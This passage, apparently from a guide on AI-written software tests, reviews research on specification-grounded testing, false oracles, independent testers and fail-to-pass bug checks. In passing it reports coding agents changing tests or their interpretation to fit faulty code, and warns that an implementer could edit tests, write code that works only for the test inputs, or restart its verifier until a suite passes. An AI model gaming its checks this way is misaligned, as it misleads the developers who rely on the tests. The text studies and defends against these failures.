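Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much it helps a test writer to have a list of the function's rules. In their main experiment, Claude models wrote small Python functions from short tickets that left out some edge cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those models, then wrote the tests in every run. It had the ticket in both conditions. In one, it was also told to try invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it was also given the list of rules and wrote one test per rule. The number of tests was the same in both conditions, and the expected values never came from the code. Sonnet 4.6 also repaired each function using the failing tests, and the repaired functions were scored on a hidden test suite.

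The repaired code was correct 38 percentage points more often with the rules. Tests written from the ticket alone rejected 33% of the functions that were already correct, while tests written from the rules rejected none.

The researchers then varied what the test writer received and counted how many of 30 faulty functions its tests caught. Tests written from a plan that split the task into cases, without the rules, caught 2. With the rules in an ordinary paragraph, they caught 27, and with the rules in a checklist, all 30. Doubling the number of tests barely helped when the writer had no rules. So most of the benefit comes from having the rules, and the checklist format adds only a little.

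The model that wrote the functions never saw the rules, so some of its faults were omissions that nothing in the ticket would have prevented. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing rules down more than the value of reading a ticket carefully. Haeri and Ghelichi also wrote the tasks themselves, which could favour their method. To check this, they added six tasks whose edge cases come from published standards, such as the check digit in ISBN book numbers. On these tasks, tests written from the rules caught every fault, while tests written from the ticket caught 32%. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, the rules made no difference.

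### Recovering the intention from the code

Many older projects have the code for a given function but no written requirement for it. Zhao and colleagues, whose Defects4J experiment showed how strongly buggy code misleads models, tested a method for this situation.

1. A model reads the method and writes a docstring, a comment that describes what the method is for and what it should return. The prompt asks it not to quote the code directly, since the code may be wrong.
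2. The researchers delete the body of the method from the prompt and put the docstring in its place. A model then writes the tests from the docstring, the signature and the rest of the class.

This takes one extra call to the model. A stronger version of the first step has the model look for logical mistakes and missing checks, then describe how the method would behave if these were fixed.

The table gives the average number of tests per model over the 318 buggy methods, with their share of all tests in brackets.

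| Prompt contains | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Methods with at least one fault-revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 138 (3.84%) | 104 (2.98%) | 45 |
| Code and docstring | 146 (3.80%) | 122 (3.17%) | 52 |
| Neither | 64 (1.62%) | 95 (2.52%) | 55 |
| Docstring | 113 (2.69%) | 187 (4.50%) | 73 |
| Docstring, after a search for mistakes | 87 (1.91%) | 230 (4.98%) | 87 |

Replacing the buggy code with the simple docstring raised the number of fault-revealing tests by 79%, and the stronger docstring more than doubled it. The same models wrote 304 fault-revealing tests when the prompt contained the fixed code, so the stronger docstring closed about 63% of the gap in fault-revealing tests between buggy-code and fixed-code prompts.

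Keeping the code beside the docstring removed most of the gain, presumably because the model still took its expected values from the code. The number of fault-enforcing tests even rose slightly, from 138 to 146. Deleting the code without replacing it produced the fewest fault-enforcing tests. But the models then had no description of the behaviour and were often guessing, so only 57% of the tests passed on either the buggy or the fixed version, compared with 81% for the docstring.

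One of the bugs shows what the search for mistakes adds. The method builds HTML for a tooltip, and the buggy version inserts the text without escaping it (converting characters, such as quotation marks, that would break the HTML). In the simple docstring, the text "should be properly escaped", which reads like advice to the caller. Three of the tests written from it enforced the fault, and none revealed it. The docstring written after the search made the method itself responsible for escaping, and five of the tests written from it revealed the fault, while none enforced it.

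A docstring can also describe the buggy behaviour as if it were correct. The researchers read all 636 docstrings that two of the models wrote with the stronger prompt, and sorted them by whether they described the buggy or the correct behaviour. "Detected" is the number of methods for which the model then wrote at least one fault-revealing test.

| Docstring | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detected | Qwen3-Coder-Plus | Detected |
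|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the correct behaviour | 198 (62%) | 80 | 151 (47%) | 55 |
| Keeps the bug | 48 (15%) | 6 | 66 (21%) | 14 |
| Neither | 72 (23%) | 14 | 101 (32%) | 17 |

The tests enforced the bug for half of the methods when Gemini's docstring described the buggy behaviour, and for 7% when it described the correct behaviour. A correct docstring led to a fault-revealing test only 40% of the time for Gemini and 36% for Qwen, so a correct description often isn't enough to produce a test that applies it to an input that exposes the bug.

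Formal specifications inherit errors in a similar way. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications that a verification tool can check. The models produced a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. When an incorrect program passed verification, the cause was more often a specification that repeated the program's error than one that was too weak to catch it.

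A developer usually doesn't know whether the code is buggy, so Zhao and colleagues also ran their method on the fixed versions. The share of tests that failed on correct code rose from 37.5% to 39.0%, and line coverage rose from 71.5% to 75.1%. The failure rates look high partly because they seem to include tests that don't compile, about a fifth of all tests in both conditions. If they do, the share of tests that compiled but failed on correct code rose from roughly 16% to 19%, a larger increase than in the overall failure rate.

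On the buggy versions, about 22% of the tests that ran and failed revealed the fault when the model was given the docstring, compared with 15% when it was given the code. In both cases most failures came from wrong tests, which is another reason to record the requirement sentence that each expected value is based on.

The docstring also helped when the model revised its tests after seeing error messages. Over three rounds, the model gained 36 fault-revealing tests and 18 fault-enforcing ones, roughly the reverse of what happened with the buggy code in the prompt.

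The method would probably not catch the shop's bug. A model that reads `if amount > 100` would describe a discount on orders over 100 euros, because nothing in that line indicates that an order of exactly 100 should qualify. Models can recover conventions that thousands of programs share, such as escaping text in HTML, but a shop's discount policy isn't one of them. The paper lists domain-specific systems as a limitation. Tests should come from a written requirement where one exists, and from a docstring inferred from the code only as a fallback.

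### When the description is there and the tests still miss

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of input from the choice of expected result. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference version. It detects the fault only if its expected result also exposes the difference. The test `price(100) == 100` triggers the shop's fault but doesn't detect it.

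The researchers collected 73,785 faulty Python programs that five models had written. They discarded every fault that more than a quarter of the available tests could trigger and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, 6,066 in all. The models then wrote test suites for these programs. The test inputs triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but the expected results exposed only 1% to 2% of the faults.

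They then took the tests that triggered a fault, removed the expected results, hid the faulty program, and asked the models to fill in the results from the task description. This is the same procedure as in the shop example, except that the models were given the input. The best result was GPT-5-mini's on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. The average gain was about 6.6 percentage points, and the new suites detected an average of 8.5% of the faults over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini's detection rate on one small benchmark fell from 2.7% to zero.

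These rates are out of all the faults, including those that no input in the suite triggered. GPT-5-mini's suites on BigCodeBench triggered 77% of the faults, so even with the description and a triggering input, it derived an expected result that exposed the fault only a little over a third of the time.

Two features of the study make the numbers look worse than they would in everyday work. The faults are the hardest that the researchers could find, and many of the discarded ones were easy (about 16% of all the faults failed more than 99% of the tests). Models also wrote some of the programs from descriptions that the researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete, which made misunderstandings more likely. The improvement appears only in suites selected by mutation testing, which seeds small faults and keeps the tests that detect them. For suites selected by coverage, the detection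 rates before and after are identical. The researchers explain this by saying that only the assertions changed, but better assertions should improve those suites too, so the new ones may never have been included in those suites.

A small pilot produced much higher numbers, but it measured something easier. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, took ten bugs from Lang, one of the Java projects in Defects4J. They wrote a requirement in everyday language from each fix, then asked five models for code that decides what the right output is, without showing them the program. They compared the models' answers with those of their own oracle on a set of test cases. DeepSeek-V3 agreed on 88.9% of the cases on average, Llama 3 on 87.0%, and the weakest model, Mistral-7B, on 66.2%. All five models matched the oracle on every case for a bug about time zones, but did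 badly on one that involved choosing a number type from the count of digits.

An oracle can be right in most cases and still miss the fault. One that starts the shop's discount just above 100 euros gives the right price for 199 of the 200 whole-euro orders from 1 to 200, an accuracy of 99.5%, but it gets the 100-euro order wrong, and only that order exposes the fault. The pilot's requirements may also be better aimed at the bug than an ordinary ticket, because Ma and Eisty wrote them with the fix in front of them. They found no link between how ambiguous a requirement was and how well the models did, but they could hardly have detected one with ten bugs and ambiguity scores from a single model. Their results suggest that models can often turn a clear rule into a correct check, but get some rules wrong, especially rules about numbers.

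Bodicoat and colleagues tested how much context a model needs to write assertions. They took 36 recent bugs from open-source Java projects and removed the assertions from tests known to expose each one. GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, both old models now, then wrote new assertions. An attempt succeeded if the test failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

| The model sees | Success | Compiled | Success among compiled |
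|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 40.7% | 49.4% | 83% |
| Test and buggy method | 40.4% | 59.2% | 68% |
| Test and whole class | 53.6% | 76.3% | 70% |

The last column is the first divided by the second. Showing the whole class gave the best overall result, mostly because more of the code compiled. Among the assertions that compiled, those written with no program code in view were right most often, which suggests that the advice to hide the code still holds. The evidence isn't firm, because the bugs behind those assertions may have been easier. The pattern fits the design that worked on Defects4J, which removed only the suspect method and kept the names, constructors and other methods that a test needs in order to compile.

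Prompts that asked for long reasoning did worse than a plain request (31.1% success for chain-of-thought against 54.6%), again mostly because fewer of the tests compiled. When the models could see the whole class, 70.8% of the tests failed on the buggy version, but about a quarter of those also failed on the fixed version. In a sample of the output, the researchers found assertions about unrelated behaviour, guesses where there was too little context, and comparisons of whole objects where the test needed a single value. The study included no code that was correct to begin with, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms on such code.

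### Vague requirements and false oracles

A vague requirement makes it easy to write a false oracle. Haeri and Ghelichi's first example is a ticket for a function that turns the text "2-5" into the list 2, 3, 4, 5. The ticket doesn't cover "5-1". Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a function that raises an error for that input, but a tester could just as reasonably expect an empty list or the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A test for either result would reject the function even though it doesn't violate the ticket.

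An agent usually reacts to such a failure by changing the code. Haeri and Ghelichi give the example of a function that formats durations. The correct output for one hour is "1h", so a test that expects "1h 0m 0s" pushes the repair towards the wrong format. When they used functions from Python's standard library as the correct answers, tests written from the ticket alone rejected correct code 68% of the time.

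The chance of a clash is easy to work out. Suppose a requirement allows several readings with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the person or model writing the code picks one independently of whoever writes the test. Then

P(they differ) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If the three shipping answers are equally likely, the code and the test differ two times in three. If their probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, the two differ only 18.5% of the time. But if the shop wants one of the unlikely readings, the code and the test agree on the most likely reading, which is wrong, 81% of the time, and the suite passes. Vague text therefore produces false oracles when the readings differ and hidden faults when they agree on the wrong one.

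Models interpret the same sentence in different ways. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) rewrote 1,304 programming tasks into 5,216 unclear versions, which were either vague or ambiguous in their words, grammar or meaning. When asked several times to do the same task, models frequently wrote programs that were incompatible with each other. Human teams also interpret the same text differently. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) compared two independently built implementations of mobile-network software at points where the official specifications, though far longer and more careful than a ticket, were incomplete. It found 60 groups of cases in which the implementations behaved differently. In 32 of those groups their actions conflicted, for example when one accepted a message that the other rejected.

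This suggests an easy way to find open questions. An agent can have a model answer each row of the input table several times in separate sessions, and treat any row with more than one answer as open. The method finds only the ambiguities that the model resolves differently across sessions. If every session assumes that shipping doesn't count, the table shows no disagreement, and the question goes unnoticed until a customer complains.

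If a row is open, the agent should ask the user. If nobody can answer yet, it can state its assumption in the code and in its work report, and test only inputs for which all the readings give the same result. If it writes an exact assertion for an open row, later agents will treat its guess as a settled rule.

### When nobody knows the exact value

When nobody can supply the expected value, a test can check a metamorphic relation between outputs instead. Suppose the shop adds a product search. Nobody knows how many products a search for "shoes" should return, but the same search with a price limit of 50 euros must return only products that the first search also found. A relation needs the same care as an exact value. The plausible relation "a larger order never costs less" would make a test reject this shop's correct function, because an order of 99 euros costs 99 and an order of 100 costs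 90. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, treats writing a relation and establishing where it holds as separate tasks. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, a generator that checked general properties on many random inputs caught 28 of the 30 faulty functions, but it also invented requirements that the specification didn't contain.

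## Choosing who writes the tests and what they may see

Deriving an expected result from the requirement works only if whoever writes the test uses the requirement. An agent that has already written the code tends to rely on the code instead. Konstantinou and colleagues found that such an agent's tests detect 14% of the faults in its code, while tests that the same model writes in a fresh session detect 25%. A developer can also have a different model or a person write the tests. The choice of writer determines which mistakes the code and the tests can still share.

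### Four possible testers

A tester has context-level independence if it does not share the implementer's conversation, reasoning or tests, and model-level independence if it is a different model from the implementer.

| Who writes the tests | What the tester sees | What the implementer gets back | Mistakes that code and tests can still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same conversation | everything, including the code and the reasoning behind it | everything, since it owns the tests | copied values, misreadings, forgotten cases |
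| Same model, fresh context | requirement and signatures, and perhaps the code later | full tests or only counterexamples | misreadings and omissions typical of that model |
| Different model | the same material | the same | misreadings common to many models, gaps in the requirement |
| Person | the requirement, plus whatever the person knows about its purpose | the same, or a bug report | gaps that the person doesn't notice either |

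Testing in the same conversation takes little effort and finds faults. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who finds automated tests mostly mediocre but says the model "almost always finds issues" when it writes them in the same context. This is plausible because writing a test makes the agent call its own function, and a crash or a forgotten case shows up even if the agent has misread the requirement. The discount fault would survive because the agent would still test for a discount that starts above 100.

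The developer gives a tester in a fresh context the requirement sentence, the line about shipping and the signature `price(amount)`. The tester can't copy a value from code it hasn't seen. It also didn't write the code, so when a test fails it has less reason to change the expected value from 90 to 100. But if it can run the program, it could still paste the output into its tests, so it should write down its expected values first.

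The implementer's interpretation of the task can also reach the tester through the instructions. Many coding agents can start a helper session and write its instructions. If the agent writes "test that orders above 100 euros get 10% off", the helper will expect `price(100) == 100` without seeing the function. According to Sion and April, a separate tester reduces shared mistakes only if it doesn't inherit the implementer's interpretation through the code, the rationale or the tests. The helper should therefore get the user's own words.

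Software engineers recommended separate testers long before agents existed. Sion and April cite a standard textbook that advises programmers against testing their own programs, and IEEE Std 1012, which distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. They adapt all three to agents. Technical independence concerns the context and the model. Managerial independence means that the builder's loop doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier (their word for the tester). A fresh context helps little if the implementing agent can restart the verifier until a suite passes. Incentive independence, which replaces the financial kind, means that nobody rewards the verifier for a passing result.

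AgentCoder, which Dong Huang and colleagues first posted in 2023, was an early attempt to divide the work between language models. One agent wrote the code, another designed the tests, and the system used the test results to refine the code. AgentCoder aimed to produce better code, whereas Sion and April ask whether the tests are good enough evidence to justify a release.

### What the implementer gets back

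When a test fails, the tester can hand over the whole test file or only a counterexample. In Sion and April's design, a counterexample names the requirement that the program violated, the input and the observed behaviour. For the shop it would look like this:

```
Requirement: "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off"
Input:       price(100)
Observed:    100
```

The implementer has to go back to the sentence and work out the 90 itself, which gives it another chance to notice the word "or". With the full test file, it could rerun every test after each edit and find the cause faster, but it could also edit the tests or write code that works only for their inputs. A later section covers this problem.

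Sion and April also do not let the verifier propose a fix, because a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder. Their builder may reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification, because a separate tester can also write false oracles.

### Why separate authors can fail together

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program.

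Students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

They calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input if failures were independent. If version i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

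P₀ = ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ)

The remaining probability, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the chance of a coincident failure. The versions failed together far more often than the independence model predicts. Ganssle, of The Embedded Muse newsletter, quotes the researchers' conclusion that, for this particular problem, the model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers published a reply.

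A theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee showed why nobody should expect independence. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions by separate authors both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Suppose each author has probability θ of failing on a given input, and θ varies by input. If two authors failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so separate authors fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest.

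Suppose one order in a hundred is for exactly 100 euros, and 30% of authors misread the rule for those orders, while everybody gets the other orders right. An average author then gets 0.3% of orders wrong. If failures were independent, two authors would both be wrong on 0.0009% of orders, but they are both wrong on 0.09%, a hundred times as many. When the implementer has misread the rule, a separate tester who tries the 100-euro order has a 30% chance of misreading it too, and the test then passes despite the fault. The other 70% of testers would catch the fault, so separation is still useful.

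*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems running 23 models. Each model wrote a program in Python, another in Rust and a third in Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 opening cases, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. On 429 inputs, more than one of the other 21 failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

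When two programs from different agents each failed on at least one input, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%). For programs from the same agent, it was 34 of 52 pairs (65%). Using a different agent therefore reduced identical failures only modestly.

The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through all three points instead, which is larger when the triangle is obtuse. A tester who made the same mistake while working out expected values would approve the faulty programs. The specification was also ambiguous about how to measure an angle in another part of the program, and choosing a different test author would not fix that.

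Ron and colleagues also let every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of the drop came from outvoting one very bad program with 10,469 failures, since the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting, like a separate tester, works well against one author's mistakes but badly when several authors make the same mistake.

### A fresh context on three small services

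Sion and April tested context-level and model-level independence directly in an October 2026 study. They registered the models, budgets, hypotheses and statistical tests before running it.

The study used three small services written as Python classes, each with ten written requirements. Sion and April wrote the first, which manages documents and payments. To avoid testing only their own ideas, they had two other models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, write a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. The services contained 46 seeded faults, each a small edit to a correct reference version. A few simple visible tests missed all of these faults, and a larger hidden suite caught them.

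In every run, a builder (Claude Sonnet 5.5) received the specification and the visible tests, wrote the program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to fix failures. Four kinds of verifier then started from the builder's program and wrote tests in a fresh context:

- Sonnet 5.5 with only the specification and the name of the class.
- Sonnet 5.5 with the specification and the code.
- Sonnet 5.5 with the specification first, then the code after its first tests were final.
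- GPT-5.5, from another provider, with the specification first and then the code.

Verifiers that saw the code could read it but not change it. They also received up to six deliberately altered versions of the program that their tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. Failures went back to the builder as counterexamples, for at most three rounds. Each service went through five runs.

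| Tests by | Documents (14 faults) | Booking (17) | Loans (15) | Average detection | False oracles | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% | none |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |
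| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% | 69,800 |

The fresh Sonnet verifier that worked in both stages detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often. A difference like this would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006 after correction for the two hypotheses). On the loans service, every condition with Sonnet found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so a separate verifier added nothing there.

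The builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, so its tests had no misreading of the specification to repeat. The gain came entirely from testing behaviour that the builder had implemented correctly but never tested. In the payments service, for example, a client sends a key with each payment so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties this key to the user, and the builder's code did so, but none of its tests checked this. One of the seeded faults tied the key to the login session instead, and a similar one affected the markers for paging through a list. The builder's tests detected neither fault in ten attempts, while the two-stage Sonnet verifier detected them in six.

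These tests would therefore protect the services against later edits that break something. The study can't show how often a fresh context catches a misreading like the shop's `>`, because no such misreading occurred. Sion and April acknowledge that a strong builder and precise specifications may have prevented such misreadings.

The correctness of the programs also affects the comparison between specification-first and code-aware testing. A verifier that saw the code from the start detected more faults than one that saw only the specification, unlike in the experiments where seeing the code made tests worse. Because the code was correct, it couldn't mislead the verifier, and reading it showed which inputs to test. Only the code-aware verifier received the altered versions, which also revealed gaps in its tests. If the program had been faulty, the same verifier might have copied the fault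 into its tests.

A verifier can write tests from the specification alone and then write more after seeing the code, so there is no need to choose between the two. In the two-stage Sonnet condition, the specification stage accounted for most of the detections: 186 came from both stages, 27 only from the specification stage and 7 only from the code stage. Verifiers working from the specification also asked about some of the five points that Sion and April had deliberately left open in the documents service, such as whether a payment key may be empty. The builder and the verifier that saw the code from the start asked about none of them.

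GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than Sonnet on 13 of the 46 and did not detect more on any. The study compared only one pair of models, and the difference may come from ability or effort, so this result doesn't show that a second provider is useless. GPT-5.5 used just over half as many tokens as Sonnet under the same two-stage procedure, though this comparison is rough because providers count tokens differently.

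The false-oracle rates were low, between 0.7% and 2.3% for the verifiers, but Sion and April first measured 7% to 11%. After the runs, they found that their test harness, the program that runs the tests, called every test function without arguments. Parametrised tests, which run one function on a list of inputs, therefore crashed on every program, including the reference version. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. In one run the builder had identified the cause and rightly kept its code unchanged.

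Because the harness excluded these tests from the detection figures, the table understates what the verifiers could detect. When Sion and April rescored the same tests without the defect, the two-stage Sonnet verifier made 221 of 230 possible detections, still more than the builder's 196. Most of the genuine false oracles required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the system can't encode. The specifications were unusually precise, so ordinary tickets would probably produce more false oracles.

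Based on the table, the specification-only verifier detected 13 more faults than the builder's tests over the 15 runs, the code-aware one 20 more, and the two-stage one 24 more. That comes to roughly 78,000, 57,000 and 79,000 tokens per additional fault. The code-aware verifier looks the most efficient, but it benefited from reading code that was always correct.

### Splitting coder and tester on harder code

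*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) includes programs that agents got wrong. The study used 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method that computes how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. They ran each configuration five times on every task, for 85 runs per configuration.

The study first examined how single agents check their own work. Six models worked in two agent systems that let them run and revise code. Of their submissions, 249 were wrong even though the agents had tested them. Three language models classified the errors in the agents' checks, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where the three disagreed.

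| Error in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 wrong submissions |
|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% |
| The checks were too general to show that the numbers were right | 70.3% |
| The tests shared an assumption or error with the code | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test or its interpretation to fit the code | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after testing and didn't test it again | 6.0% |
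| The assertions were too loose | 4.4% |

The percentages overlap because a submission can have several errors. The third row gives a rough count of shared mistakes, which are usually hard to measure. In one case, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both the program and the tests' expected values, so its tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. Omissions were more common. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a simulation only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the program failed on a distorted shape. A tester in a fresh context could help with either problem, though it might leave out the same cases.

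Hamdi and colleagues then gave coding and testing to separate agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and tried each agent in both roles. Both agents received the task specification, and each kept its own conversation. The tester could run the compiled program but not see its source code. It built up a suite of tests and reran it on every new version. The coder received written feedback and the names of the failing tests. The feedback could suggest corrections, which is not allowed in Sion and April's design. Only the tester could approve the final version.

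The last column is the estimated chance that three separate attempts at a task all succeed.

| Coder | Tester | Correct programs out of 85 | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | none | 70 | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | none | 74 | 79.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 84.7% |

With a tester, Astra improved by nine programs and Fable by only one. Fable became more consistent, but its estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts fell slightly, from 93.5% to 91.8%. In both pairings, almost all the remaining failures came from the same two tasks, on which a tester hardly changed the results. In ten attempts at these tasks, Astra succeeded three times without a tester and four times with one, while Fable succeeded twice without a tester and once with one. The rest of Astra's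 improvement came on tasks it had solved at least twice in five attempts without a tester.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a separate tester. The models couldn't execute code in the single-response runs, while both agents could in the paired runs. Execution alone helped other models. Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 78.8% correct to 85.9% in the simpler of the two single-agent systems. Hamdi and colleagues didn't run Astra or Fable alone with execution, and they call the experiment exploratory. They recommend comparing separate and single agents with the same computing budget.

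In one run, the tester found an error the coder had missed. Fable's first program for a problem with rubber-like material matched a known exact solution almost perfectly, but it failed seven of Astra's 15 tests, which used other loads and shapes. After a correction, it still failed four. Astra then added a test that moved the whole edge of the body by the same amount, which should move every interior point equally. The program put an interior point in the wrong place, and Fable found and fixed a wrong derivative. The final version passed all 27 accumulated tests and the independent evaluation. Astra had not removed any tests.

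The 85 runs with Astra as coder and Fable as tester cost 65.72 dollars, or about 77 cents each. The single-agent runs with Claude Opus 5 cost about 45 cents each.

### Does a different model or a person find more?

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 documents and pieces of code written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are right. A fresh session of Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On code alone, Opus 4.6 did slightly better, with 40.7% against 37.2%. The reviewers listed errors instead of writing tests, so the results apply only partly to writing tests.

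Even the fresh session scored barely higher than a review in the original conversation (27.1%). A smaller model from another provider, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0%.

However, the reviewers found partly different errors. Together, one review by each model matched 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from mixing models. Song reports that some of the same-model records can't be checked against raw output. The material was in Korean, and a program matched the findings to the planted errors, so small differences mean little.

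Choosing a tester by its coding ability can also go wrong. Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write finite element tests without running them, and counted a test as successful if it accepted the reference version and rejected the prepared faulty ones. Fable 5.1 was the best coder, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs in 54.1% of its attempts, yet 74.3% of its tests succeeded. Test success rates don't predict everything, however. Fable was the tester in the pairing that did best, although the two pairings differed by only four programs out of 85.

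The evidence that models share weaknesses is stronger. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that errors in model-written programs cluster much more tightly than human errors, and that model-written tests reflect the models' own error patterns and miss many human mistakes.

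People also find different bugs than coding agents do. *PROBE* (2026) sorted bugs in existing software into 33 types and compared the ones coding agents reported with the ones maintainers had fixed. The mix of types was similar from agent to agent but quite different for the maintainers. Of the bugs maintainers had fixed, 10.8% appeared only in a specific environment, compared with 0.7% of the agents' bugs. Some of this difference may reflect what maintainers choose to fix, since the researchers judged most of the agents' other findings valid too. Still, a person will often notice things that two models missed, whereas a third model is likely to notice much the same things as the first two.

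### When separation is worth its cost

Suppose one change in five contains a fault, and a fresh context raises detection by 11 percentage points, as it did in the Python exercises. The separate tester then catches one additional fault in about every 45 changes. At 67,400 tokens per change, it uses about three million tokens for each additional fault caught, or 15 dollars at an assumed price of 5 dollars per million tokens. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the token count comes from services with ten requirements each and the detection rates come from small exercises with faults chosen to be hard.

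Fifteen dollars is a small price for finding a fault in checkout or access control, but too much to spend on a script that someone will run once. A single formatting function seldom needs a separate tester. One is more useful when many rules interact, as in a payment service with users, sessions and retries, because the author may forget some of the combinations.

Separation helps little when the code is the only description of what the program should do, because the tester has nothing else to work from. It is also unnecessary for a change that should preserve behaviour, such as moving a function to another file, because regression oracles taken from the old version are enough.

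Where separation is worthwhile, the evidence favours this order:

1. Start a fresh session of a strong model and give it the user's original words and the signatures, without the implementer's summary, code or tests.
2. Have it list open questions before it writes any tests, and put them to the user.
3. Have it write the tests with their requirement sentences, and store them where the implementer can't edit them.
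4. Run the tests and return counterexamples. If the implementer disputes one, it must quote the requirement, and the user decides when the text doesn't.
5. Let the tester read the code to find further inputs, but have it take the expected results from the requirement.

If the budget allows a second tester, a strong model from another provider is a reasonable choice because it may find different faults, but the studies so far don't justify paying for one by default. A person's time is better spent answering questions the ticket leaves open than writing a complete test suite. For example, the ticket doesn't say whether shipping counts towards the 100 euros, but the shop's owner can settle that in a minute.

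## Confirming a bug fix with a test that fails before it and passes after

Suppose the shop releases its `price` function with the faulty `>`, and a customer complains about paying the full 100 euros for an order of exactly 100. A developer hands the complaint to an agent. Unlike when the code was new, the agent now has a version of the program that is known to be wrong. A test for the bug should fail on that version and pass on the repaired one. This is called a fail-to-pass test.

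### The procedure

1. Write the test before editing the code. The complaint supplies the input, 100, and the requirement supplies the expected result, 90, since the customer mentioned only the wrong price.
2. Run the test on the old code. If it passes, it doesn't reproduce the bug, or the website runs a different version from the one on the developer's machine.
3. Read the failure message. `assert 100 == 90` matches the complaint. `ModuleNotFoundError` means that the test never reached the function.
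4. Fix the code and leave the test alone.
5. Run the new test, then the whole suite.
6. Undo the fix but keep the test, and run it again. It should fail with the same message as before. Then restore the fix.

The commands below carry out the last step with Git, which records versions of files, and pytest, which runs Python tests. They assume the agent hasn't yet committed the fix (recorded it as a new version).

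```
git stash push -- shop.py    # put the old code back, keep the new test
pytest test_price.py         # should fail with "assert 100 == 90"
git stash pop                # restore the fix
pytest                       # every test should pass
```

The last step is useful even though the agent has already seen the test fail. While working on the fix, the agent may also have repaired the test's setup, installed a missing package or edited the assertion, and any of these can turn a failure into a pass. Undoing only the fix leaves those changes in place, so if the test fails again, the fix must be what makes it pass. The step also exposes a test that the agent rewrote after the fix and never saw fail.

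### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

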